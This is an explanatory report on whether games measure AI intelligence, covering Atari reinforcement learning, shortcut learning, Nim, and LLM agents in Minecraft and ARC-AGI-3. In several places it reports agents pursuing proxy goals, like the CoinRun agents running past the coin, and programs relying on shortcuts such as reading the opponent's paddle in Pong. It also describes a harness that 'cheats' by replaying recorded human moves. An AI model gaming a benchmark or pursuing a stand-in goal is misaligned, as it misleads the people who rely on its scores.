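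According to IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese-language report, Astra built a semi-automatic farm for killing monsters called blazes and collected six of the rods they drop. It also killed several Endermen, another kind of monster, and took three ender pearls. Rods and pearls are used to make Eyes of Ender, which open the way to the dragon. The gateway takes up to twelve eyes, each made from one pearl and half a rod, so Astra had enough rods for twelve eyes but only a quarter of the pearls. Vals AI said that no AI system had got further in the game, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

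Astra kept its valuables in a chest beside its bed, where its character would reappear after dying. A creeper, a monster that explodes, blew up both. Astra then spent several hours only growing potatoes, while viewers urged it to continue the adventure. It kept reminding itself to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also became wary of green things, since creepers are green, and at one point noted that a tall green object ahead was sugar cane.

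The press called the model sad and defeated. IT之家 reports that researchers have not settled whether it was simulating an emotion or its behaviour had degraded after a loss. A language model chooses each step based on the text in its context, so having much of that text be about a disaster may also have made cautious steps more likely. Growing potatoes is sensible in Minecraft for a while, and the model had no score to show that hours were passing without progress.

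In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that people stick to their chosen goals even when this looks irrational. They argue that this attachment has several benefits, including sustaining motivation when there is no immediate and tangible reward.

A month later the Gemini agents recovered from similar losses. One burned to death while carrying twelve portions of blaze powder, and a monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, one agent sent the others a rule to prevent a repeat, and two minutes later another explained the cause and a fix. When an agent drowned carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, that agent and a teammate each told a third agent exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and the third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. The dragon killed the agents 69 times, and they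 wrote down new rules between attempts.

Four Gemini agents with a shared memory played on the Easy setting, and each test was run only once, so the contrast does not show that Gemini is generally better than Astra at coping with setbacks. But both runs show that a game with a clear win condition can test persistence and recovery, which a game that gives rewards every second hardly tests.

### Does life supply a reward too?

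In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, defended the idea of a single reward. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a squirrel rewarded for keeping its hunger down. To do that in a real wood, it has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it has buried food and deal with other squirrels. These abilities don't need separate rewards.

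If that is right, having a reward does not make games unlike life. But the hypothesis gives little support for using Breakout as a test of general intelligence. The squirrel's reward is as simple as a game score, and the squirrel needs intelligence because the wood it lives in is complex. Silver and colleagues' argument therefore favours games with complex worlds over simple ones, and gives no reason to prefer games without a score.

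Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, which argued that one number poorly represents conflicting needs and that agents should keep the needs separate. Keramati and Gutkin's formula shows that a single number can reflect competing needs, but only if someone has set how much each one counts.

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues found a more technical limit on what rewards can express. In their example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction, provided it always goes the same way. A reward that depends only on the agent's current square and move cannot express this task, because if always going north and always going south are both optimal, switching between them is optimal too. The limit is fairly mild, because a reward that also depended on the agent's first move could express the task.

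Evolution is a weaker parallel than hunger because, although it selects animals that leave descendants, no animal receives a signal each time its chances of leaving them improve. Langosco and colleagues note that people mostly pursue stand-ins such as food and love, and care less about having as many descendants as possible. They compare this to the CoinRun agents, which learned to go right because going right had always led to the coin. The comparison suggests that learning a stand-in for the official goal is not evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, because people do it too.

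### Clear criteria at work, and games without them

Much skilled human work has a clear test of success. A bridge has to stay up, a program has to pass its tests, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. People don't think less of mathematicians because their proofs can be checked. A clear win condition makes success easy to recognise, but not necessarily easy to achieve.

People often created the clarity on purpose. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) urges engineers to build kind systems. Critics can fairly reply that somebody first had to decide which bridge to build, and that AI has advanced quickly in programming and mathematics partly because computers can mark the answers. These points show that games leave out an important part of skilled work, but games still include a large part of it.

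A goal that nobody stated in advance can still have a clear score once somebody has thought of it. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) collected single-player games that people had made up and wrote each one as a short program that calculates a score. A model then generated new games of the same kind. When these stayed close to the human examples, human judges could not tell them from games that people had invented.

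The remaining question is whether a machine can think of goals for itself. Many games leave that to the player, and some tests make use of this. BASALT uses Minecraft tasks without a programmed reward, and other research uses the online space game EVE Online. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the task altogether. They put 13 copies of an AI coding assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each had 30 hours, a body it controlled through text commands, and files for notes. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no goal.

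The agents built towers, drew pictures with the cubes, and played versions of basketball and bowling. One arranged eight cubes around a monument and set out to hop around the circle without touching the ground, a clear case of Suits's unnecessary obstacles. Another recorded a run of 50 juggling catches, but when it checked, it found that the cube had never left its grasp, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

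The agents also learned from playing. When the researchers later gave agents an hour to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, those with 30 hours of notes averaged 10.3 objects, against 3.5 for newcomers. But with no score to check against, some agents also kept false beliefs. One had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Its towers got taller when the researchers deleted the note.

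The model had presumably read about many human games, and someone had told it to be curious, so its goals were not entirely its own. Children also learn most of their games from other people. But the island was new, and the agents discovered things its designers didn't know, including that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher.

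## Does a high score show more than narrow pattern recognition?

Critics argue that, because of what games leave out, a player needs only to match each situation to similar ones and repeat what worked. Researchers can check this by looking for a much cruder method that gets the same score, or by changing the game slightly to see whether the player still does well. They have done both most thoroughly with Atari games, using programs trained on the same game they were later tested on.

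### How a program learned Atari games from pixels

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its scores are history now, but many later programs learn in much the same way. DQN's neural network receives pictures of the game and estimates, for each available action, how much reward will follow. This estimate is the action's Q-value. Training repeats four steps:

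1. The software shrinks the last four screens to 84 by 84 grey pixels each and passes them to the network together, so that it can detect movement.
2. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and otherwise picks one at random, so that it keeps trying new things. Early in training nearly every choice is random.
3. It saves the pictures, the action, the reward and the pictures that followed in a store of its million most recent experiences.
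4. It draws a small random batch from the store and adjusts the network so that each old estimate moves closer to a target.

The target for a stored action is:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The discount γ (gamma), set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network gives "move left" a Q-value of 5.0, the ball then breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action in the next situation has a Q-value of 4.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, so training raises the estimate a little. Because each target includes the next estimate, credit spreads backwards from the broken brick to the movements that sent the ball there.

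During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every reward with 1, 0 or −1 according to its sign. The program therefore received the same reward for breaking a seven-point brick in Breakout as for breaking a one-point brick.

After about 600 games of Breakout, DQN was digging a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and destroy the bricks from the back, though nobody had told the network what a ball or a paddle was. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's own account of the work, calls such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". DQN can learn them without any planning. A ball behind the wall earns many rewards in quick succession, so training also raises the value estimates for the moves that led there.

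DQN is a pattern recogniser in the plain sense that it turns pictures into an action without working out what would happen next. It is more than Chollet's lookup table, because the network condenses its experience into general features rather than storing each situation separately. The score alone doesn't show how far those features apply beyond the situations it trained on.

### What "human-level" meant

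DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The comparison used this formula:

100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

Scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0 and a human tester gets 100. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN scored above 75 on this scale in more than half of the 49 Atari games. In Breakout it averaged about 401 points, compared with 32 for the tester and 2 for random play, which gives a scaled score of over 1,300. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0.

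Five years later, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first program of this kind to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard set. Earlier programs often learned nothing in games where points are rare, so the designers gave Agent57 an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned 32 ways of playing, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a controller chose among them according to which was scoring highest. The designers used the same settings for every game but trained a separate network on each.

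Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, cut this with a more economical successor called MEME. At 60 frames a second, the practice compares as follows:

| Player | Result | Most practice on any one game | As playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | Sets the reference for DQN | | about 2 hours |
| DQN, 2015 | At least 75% of the reference on 29 of 49 games | 200 million frames | 38 days |
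| Agent57, 2020 | Above the reference on 51 of 57 games | 5 billion frames | 2.6 years |
| Agent57, 2020 | Above the reference on all 57 games | 78 billion frames | 41 years |
| MEME, 2022 | Above the reference on all 57 games | 390 million frames | 75 days |

The 41 years were spent on Skiing, which gives all of its reward at the end of a run. A skier who misses a gate near the top gets no sign of the mistake until the bottom.

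The human reference score is also harder to match in some games than in others. In Skiing it is −4,337, against −17,098 for random play and −3,272 for a perfect run, so a player must ski almost perfectly to pass 100% of the human level, and nobody can score more than 108%. MuZero, another DeepMind program, reached 27,469% in Beam Rider, so a player who passes 100% there can still be far below MuZero's score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the references may understate what people can achieve.

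They also reported each program's best average during training. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had already criticised this practice in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, because a program that reaches a high score and soon loses the skill still gets credit for the peak.

### How little some games require

Machado and colleagues also tested how far a program could get without interpreting the screen. Their program, the Brute, exploited the fact that the original games are deterministic. It recorded the sequences of moves it had tried, replayed the best one so far and occasionally changed a move at random. In a 2015 comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games.

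Their remedy, sticky actions, is the one-in-four chance of a repeated action that the default Breakout now includes. It applies on every frame. This is what happened to the average scores after 50 million frames of practice:

| Game | Brute, original game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
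| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

The disturbance delays a new action by only a third of a frame on average, or less than six thousandths of a second. But one late move is enough to put the game in a situation the memorised sequence doesn't fit.

DQN's scores hardly moved after the change, so it was not replaying a memorized sequence of moves, which is the crudest version of the critics' charge. But before the change, the Brute scored almost twice as high as DQN in Asterix, and nobody could have told from the scores alone that the Brute was ignoring the screen.

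Even a program that does respond to the screen may be following a very simple rule. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) describes a program with separate components for processing the screen and choosing actions. The first built a dictionary of visual features during play, such as the background, the player's figure and an enemy in Qbert, and listed the features present on each screen. The second, a network of 6 to 18 neurons depending on the game's controls, used that list to choose an action. An evolutionary method adjusted the network between games. The program did about as well on several games as networks with a hundred times as many neurons.

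The title "Playing Atari with Six Neurons" overstates the result a little, because the six neurons only choose the actions, after a separate dictionary has converted the screen into features. But the result does suggest that much of what made these games hard for machines was reading the screen. Once a program can do that, a short rule linking features to buttons may be enough for a good score.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used an even cruder method, random search, as a baseline for its own. Random search generates networks with random settings, lets them play and keeps the best. The networks don't learn from playing. In tests on 13 games, random search outscored DQN on three and A3C, another leading method of the time, on six.

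This comparison has weaknesses. DQN had a fifth as many frames of play. The only variation between plays of a game was up to 30 idle frames at the start, and Machado and colleagues found that methods like Brute still do well under that arrangement. Such and colleagues suspected that the trained programs had got stuck in mediocre strategies. So the result reflects the learning methods of 2017 as well as the simplicity of the games.

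### When the game changes slightly

In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious, an AI company, trained A3C on their own version of Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly up the screen, a change a person would barely notice. Without further training, A3C's average score fell to about 1 point. Another program, which represented the game as objects with causes and effects, scored about 41, no worse than on the unaltered game. That program had an advantage, because it received a list of the objects while A3C had to find them in the picture. When the researchers gave A3C the objects too, it scored only about 11.

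A program may fail an altered game only because the change made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues avoided this problem by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game is running. It can stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

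In Pong, a trained program can do worse when the game is made easier. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so a program can tell the ball's height by watching its opponent. HackAtari makes the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the program. This should help, but programs that relied on the opponent's paddle did worse. Tools that highlight the important parts of the picture had not revealed this reliance, because they marked the ball and both paddles, just as they would for a program that followed the ball itself.

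Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of program on 17 games with about 30 alterations. All the programs had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, but every kind did markedly worse on the altered games, so sticky actions do not prevent shortcuts like the one in Pong. IMPALA, which held up best among the programs that learned from raw pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also had people play.

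About 130 people took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the alteration was a new maze. The researchers suggest that the players were tired or had learned safe routes that no longer worked. If the second explanation is right, people overfit too, though these players' scores fell less than the programs' did.

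The design favours people in some respects. The researchers chose those 15 alterations because most of the programs did badly on them and because they expected people to cope. People could also keep learning while they played the altered game, but the programs could not. IMPALA still averaged above the expert human reference across the altered games, so it had kept a good deal of its skill. But none of this explains the result in Pong, because a player who was following the ball would have no trouble with an opponent that stands still.

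Programs did better when given the objects in a game instead of its pixels, as in 2017. Colour changes did not affect these programs, and one type, which uses readable rules to make decisions, performed only about 20% worse overall. Most changes to how a game works still made these programs perform worse.

### Training on many levels

Training on one fixed game does not necessarily teach a program to distinguish the features that matter from incidental ones. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether variety would help, using games in which software generates new levels. In 2018 they trained programs on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of CoinRun and tested them on levels they had not seen. Programs trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000.

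In 2019 the group released Procgen, a set of 16 games of this kind. In some of them, programs had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In one experiment the programs met the levels in a fixed order, as a person playing an ordinary video game does. They got steadily further, but tests on new levels showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use. Training on more levels often raised scores on the training levels too, even though there was more to learn.

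These experiments kept the learning method and changed only the variety of training levels, so they are good evidence that much of the brittleness comes from how researchers train and test. But the new levels come from the same generator and follow the same rules, so a program can handle thousands of them and still fail if a rule changes. The levels also have to vary in the feature that matters, and they didn't for the agents that ran past the coin.

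### A game without useful partial patterns

Go programs, which learn largely by playing against themselves, have gaps too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading program, by slowly encircling its stones, a threat it failed to recognise. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) says that programs would lose to relative newcomers in such positions.

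The same article reports a more systematic failure. Søren Riis and Bei Zhou showed in the journal *Machine Learning* that the method used to train AlphaGo and its successors fails on a whole category of games. Their example was Nim, in which two players take turns removing matchsticks from one of several rows until one player cannot move and loses.

Nim has had a complete solution since 1901. Write the number of matchsticks in each row in binary and count the 1s in every column. If all the counts are even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. With rows of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the calculation is:

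| Row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three counts are even, so the first player loses this Nim position against perfect play. If one of the four rows were hidden, the other three would give no hint of who is winning, because the answer depends entirely on the hidden number. In chess or Go, someone who sees three-quarters of the board can usually make a fair guess about who is ahead. Riis and Zhou argued that neural networks depend on such partial clues. Their programs learned Nim on small boards, but learning slowed dramatically as the boards grew. Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) says that pattern learning is not enough and that abstract representations or hybrid approaches may help.

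Nim is about the clearest case critics have. The method that beat the world's best Go players cannot master this children's game, which has a one-line solution. This suggests that the method succeeded in Go because Go is the kind of game where patterns help. People may not do better just by playing, since few would discover the binary rule that way, but a person can read the rule and use it at once on any number of rows. The result counts more against relying on any one game than against games in general, because a collection that included Nim would have exposed the weakness.

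### How people learn the same games

In 2017 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded how people learn several Atari games. The players did well within minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. People started better if they first read the instructions or watched someone else play. One of the games was Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. In DeepMind's 2015 results, its DQN program had reached only about 6% of a human tester's level on Frostbite after 38 days of play.

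A natural reply is that people bring prior knowledge to a game. Kumaran and Hassabis made this point about Breakout, which most people learn quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall. By age 20, a person has been awake for roughly 13 years. That is about a third of the time Agent57 spent on Skiing, but the person's experience is far more varied.

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a small platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, which people finished in about two minutes. Then they disguised it in stages. One version replaced the familiar objects with plain coloured blocks. Others made it hard to tell which parts of the screen were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. The rules stayed the same, but people took more than 20 minutes to finish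 the most heavily disguised versions.

Knowing what a key or a ladder is mattered less than more general assumptions, such as that objects are worth investigating and that things that look the same behave the same. A learning program without any of this knowledge was much less affected by most of the disguises.

"From scratch" comparisons between people and programs therefore favor people, but it is hard to say by how much, because no experiment can remove everything a person knows. Dubey's players still understood that they were playing a game and that it had a goal. Even so, 20 minutes is far less than 38 days. Prior knowledge explains part of the difference, and the rest may come from how people explore and reason, or from knowledge that the disguises left intact.

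### Two hours of practice

Since 2019 many researchers have limited their programs to 100,000 choices per game, each held for four frames. That is a little under two hours of play, about as much as the professional tester had. They usually use a set of 26 games.

A program called BBF reached human level on this test in 2023. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports the newest result, from five BBF networks trained side by side with their estimates averaged. Its scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few easy games, such as Breakout, don't dominate. On a scale where 1 is average human performance, the five networks together scored 0.96, a single BBF scored 0.84, and a single network of about the same total size as the five scored 0.72. Higher scores may be possible, because BBF improves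 when it trains on its past experience more often, and the team limited this to save computation.

*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a single model reached 110.4% of human performance across the whole set of games, with the same limit on practice as the human players. The figure seems to be a plain average, which easy games can inflate. But one model that learns many games is a step beyond DQN, which needed a new network for each game.

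One of the critics' arguments, that programs win only through huge amounts of practice, was fair in 2015 but is now out of date for many of these games. On Chollet's definition, reaching human level after two hours of practice is much better evidence of intelligence than reaching it after 41 years.

It still applies to some games. The 26 games leave out those that need long exploration, and Kapturowski and colleagues point out that such a tight limit encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy. The limit is probably too tight for a program to learn much in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers have also been refining methods on the same 26 games for seven years, so some of the improvement may reflect what they have learned about those games. Some researchers still switch off sticky actions, as in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual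 Continuous Control* (2026).

Faster learning also doesn't show that the skill is more robust. The two-hour test scores each program on the game it practised, so a program could still do well at Pong by inferring the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle.

Specialists trained for longer remain hard to beat at the games they were trained on. *AtariBench* (2026) compared them with vision-language models, general models that take in both pictures and text, over 30 seconds of play. The specialists, a different one for each game, ranked first in 14 of 16 games.

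## How well does AI now play games it has not seen before?

At the start of 2026 the best general models made little progress in games they had not practised. By September one of them was solving unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people needed. The case against games as a test of intelligence is strongest when a system has practised a game at enormous length, so results on unfamiliar games bear directly on it. But people still disagree about how much of the improvement came from the harness around the models and how unfamiliar the games were.

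### A hundred games from the app charts

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (February 2026) compared people and models on 100 games adapted from popular titles on Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam. They started with the top 100 games in five App Store categories in each of 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then picked the games that someone could play within a few minutes, that could be reproduced in JavaScript, and that gave a measurable result.

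The researchers could not use the original games because of copyright and incompatible software. Instead, another language model wrote a new version of each game from a description, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. This took about half an hour per game. People who compared clips rated the mechanics of the new versions as very close to the originals. Players found the new versions only moderately fun, rating them 52 out of 100.

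Every version had to work with key presses alone, keep a score that rose as the player made progress, and allow pausing. Ying and colleagues explain that key presses turn each step into a multiple-choice question, which suits models that have trouble describing a mouse's path. Pausing is needed because the models respond too slowly to play in real time. So the benchmark adds several of the simplifications critics complain about and loses the swipes and taps of the original phone games.

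The games were still hard for the models. The researchers recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. A program paused the game after each second of play and showed the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and the model's own notes. The model then chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second.

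The best model's geometric mean score across all the games was 8.5, on a scale where the median human score on each game is 100. The top six models were too close together to rank. The models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30 to 40% of the games. They reached 10 to 30% of the median on most of the others, and beat it on a handful of easy games.

The 8.5 depends partly on how the researchers treated very low scores. A geometric mean falls to zero if any score is zero, so they raised every score below 1 to 1. If 35 of the scores had been zero and the floor had been 0.1 rather than 1, the average would have dropped to just under 4. The exact figure doesn't mean much, though the models were far behind people either way.

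A model that picks keys a second ahead cannot respond to surprises, but the models did about as badly on puzzle and turn-based games that need little coordination, so slow reactions seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. They did worst on games that human annotators had rated as demanding on memory, planning or working out hidden rules. They came close to human performance only on games that relied heavily on a single ability.

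A two-minute test measures how quickly someone picks up a casual game rather than how well they master a deep one. The models all date from 2025, so the result describes AI at the start of 2026, not later models.

In the spring, Julian Togelius, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle argued in a position paper for a much harder test. A system would have to learn every game in a top-100 chart, each in about the time a person takes, which could be dozens of hours. Failing one game would mean failing the test. The weakness of using popular games is that guides and recorded playthroughs of them end up in training data, but new releases enter the charts all the time, so a developer could not prepare for all of them.

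### Puzzle games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3* in March, and the test has dominated the debate since. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had its own studio make 135 small games for it, based on the idea of intelligence as efficient learning.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, press an undo key or click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. A full grid takes 16,384 bits, about 7% as many as an Atari screen, but choosing one of 4,096 cells to click takes 12 bits, nearly three times as many as a joystick move. The foundation kept the controls simple and the pace slow so that the difficulty would lie in the logic.

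ARC-AGI-3 has the kind of controls and sensing that critics object to, but it differs in not explaining its goals. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each key does, what the objects are for and what counts as winning. Models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

The designers also tried to make general knowledge useless. They let the games rely on a few basic assumptions that people seem to share, such as that objects persist and can collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects act on purpose. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Dubey's experiment with the disguised platform game suggests that these rules remove the knowledge his players missed least and keep the general assumptions they relied on most.

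To check that the games differed, the developers tried to write one program that would solve two of them. If it was less than half the length of two separate programs, they considered the games too similar. They also ran software that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that luck alone could not beat any level after the easy first one. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

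Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses a "semi-private" set of 55 to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help as little as possible.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, compared with a human baseline. For each level:

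S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the player took and h is the human baseline for that level. Because the ratio is squared, a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% rather than 50%. A player who beats the baseline can score a little over 100%, which helps make up for slow levels elsewhere. The foundation says level scores are capped at 115%, but its printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%.

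Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels:

E = (1 × S<sub>1</sub> + 2 × S<sub>2</sub> + … + n × S<sub>n</sub>) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

An unfinished level scores zero, and E cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished. The final score is the average over all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. An agent finishes the first in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so E is 1.6875 / 15, or about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels. An agent can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low. The scale is also steep near the top. A system that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would score 25%, and halving its actions would raise its score to 100%.

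This measure counts only actions that affect the game, so it favours a player who can think for a long time without acting, whereas most people explore an unfamiliar game by pressing things.

### The human baseline

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public and tested them in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes.

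Ten people tried each candidate game. The foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, and sent the others back to the developers. This rule guaranteed the foundation's result that humans can solve 100% of the games. The result means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish all of them.

The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Those who gave up don't count, so on the last level of a difficult game the baseline may reflect only two or three of the best players. Participants earned their bonus for finishing, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to limit their actions. The first bias lowers the baseline and the second raises it, but the published figures are not enough to tell which is larger.

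At the launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

### How the spring models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize records every move and, where it can, the model's reasoning. Its staff went through 160 of these records, using AI coding agents to compare the reasoning with a written solution for each game, and then checked the findings by hand.

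Most often, the models noticed what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 found the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and saw the bucket dip into the paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two and scored zero.

The models also kept mistaking the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. These mistakes are the clearest evidence in this report for the critics' charge of narrow pattern recognition, because the models wrongly inferred how to play from how a game looked. They also show that wide knowledge of games can get in the way of learning a new one.

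Sometimes a model won a level on a wrong assumption about how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the opening level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was so simple that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking targets to "fill" them until the run ended. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had a similar problem, because their early successes fitted both a false rule and the true one.

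Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several others but did not commit to it. The normal tests don't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the finding about that model comes from a separate run in which ARC Prize asked it to explain itself more fully.

### Better models or better harnesses?

Scores rose in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and, two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that the model was the first to beat five of the public games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that it played four of these at or above human level. In one case, the model wrote down equations for how objects reflected, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before.

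OpenAI disputed the comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It said Sol scored low because the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the test with software that kept the reasoning between moves and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, and reported a better score than Opus 5's. ARC Prize replied that it tests every model under the same conditions, without settings that only one company offers.

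People already knew that a harness could greatly change a score. The foundation had published one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. That is cheating, but less blatant help can also raise scores. Before the launch, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without it.

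The foundation concluded from this that the models could perceive the grid and send moves well enough, since they won with the right strategy. It also concluded that some of the intelligence had come from the researchers and did not carry over to a game they hadn't planned for. The foundation therefore at first refused to count any score from a special harness on its official leaderboard.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write the game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% without it. Two Claude models together scored 99%.

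The underlying models had not changed, so they already had most of the ability that these games require. They lacked a method of testing theories against experience, which is useful for far more than these puzzles. The comparison slightly overstates Schema's improvement, since the public games are the easy ones, anybody can study them while building a harness, and the team reran weak games with a second model or setting and kept the better score. These advantages are unlikely to account for a rise from 13% to 95%.

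### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize had run the test in two ways and published both scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a provider adapter.

In the standard harness, the model's visible reply carries over to the next turn but its hidden reasoning does not, so after every move the model must write down whatever it will need later. The adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. It contains no advice about how to play.

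| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter also cost less. TNW corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high after two months.

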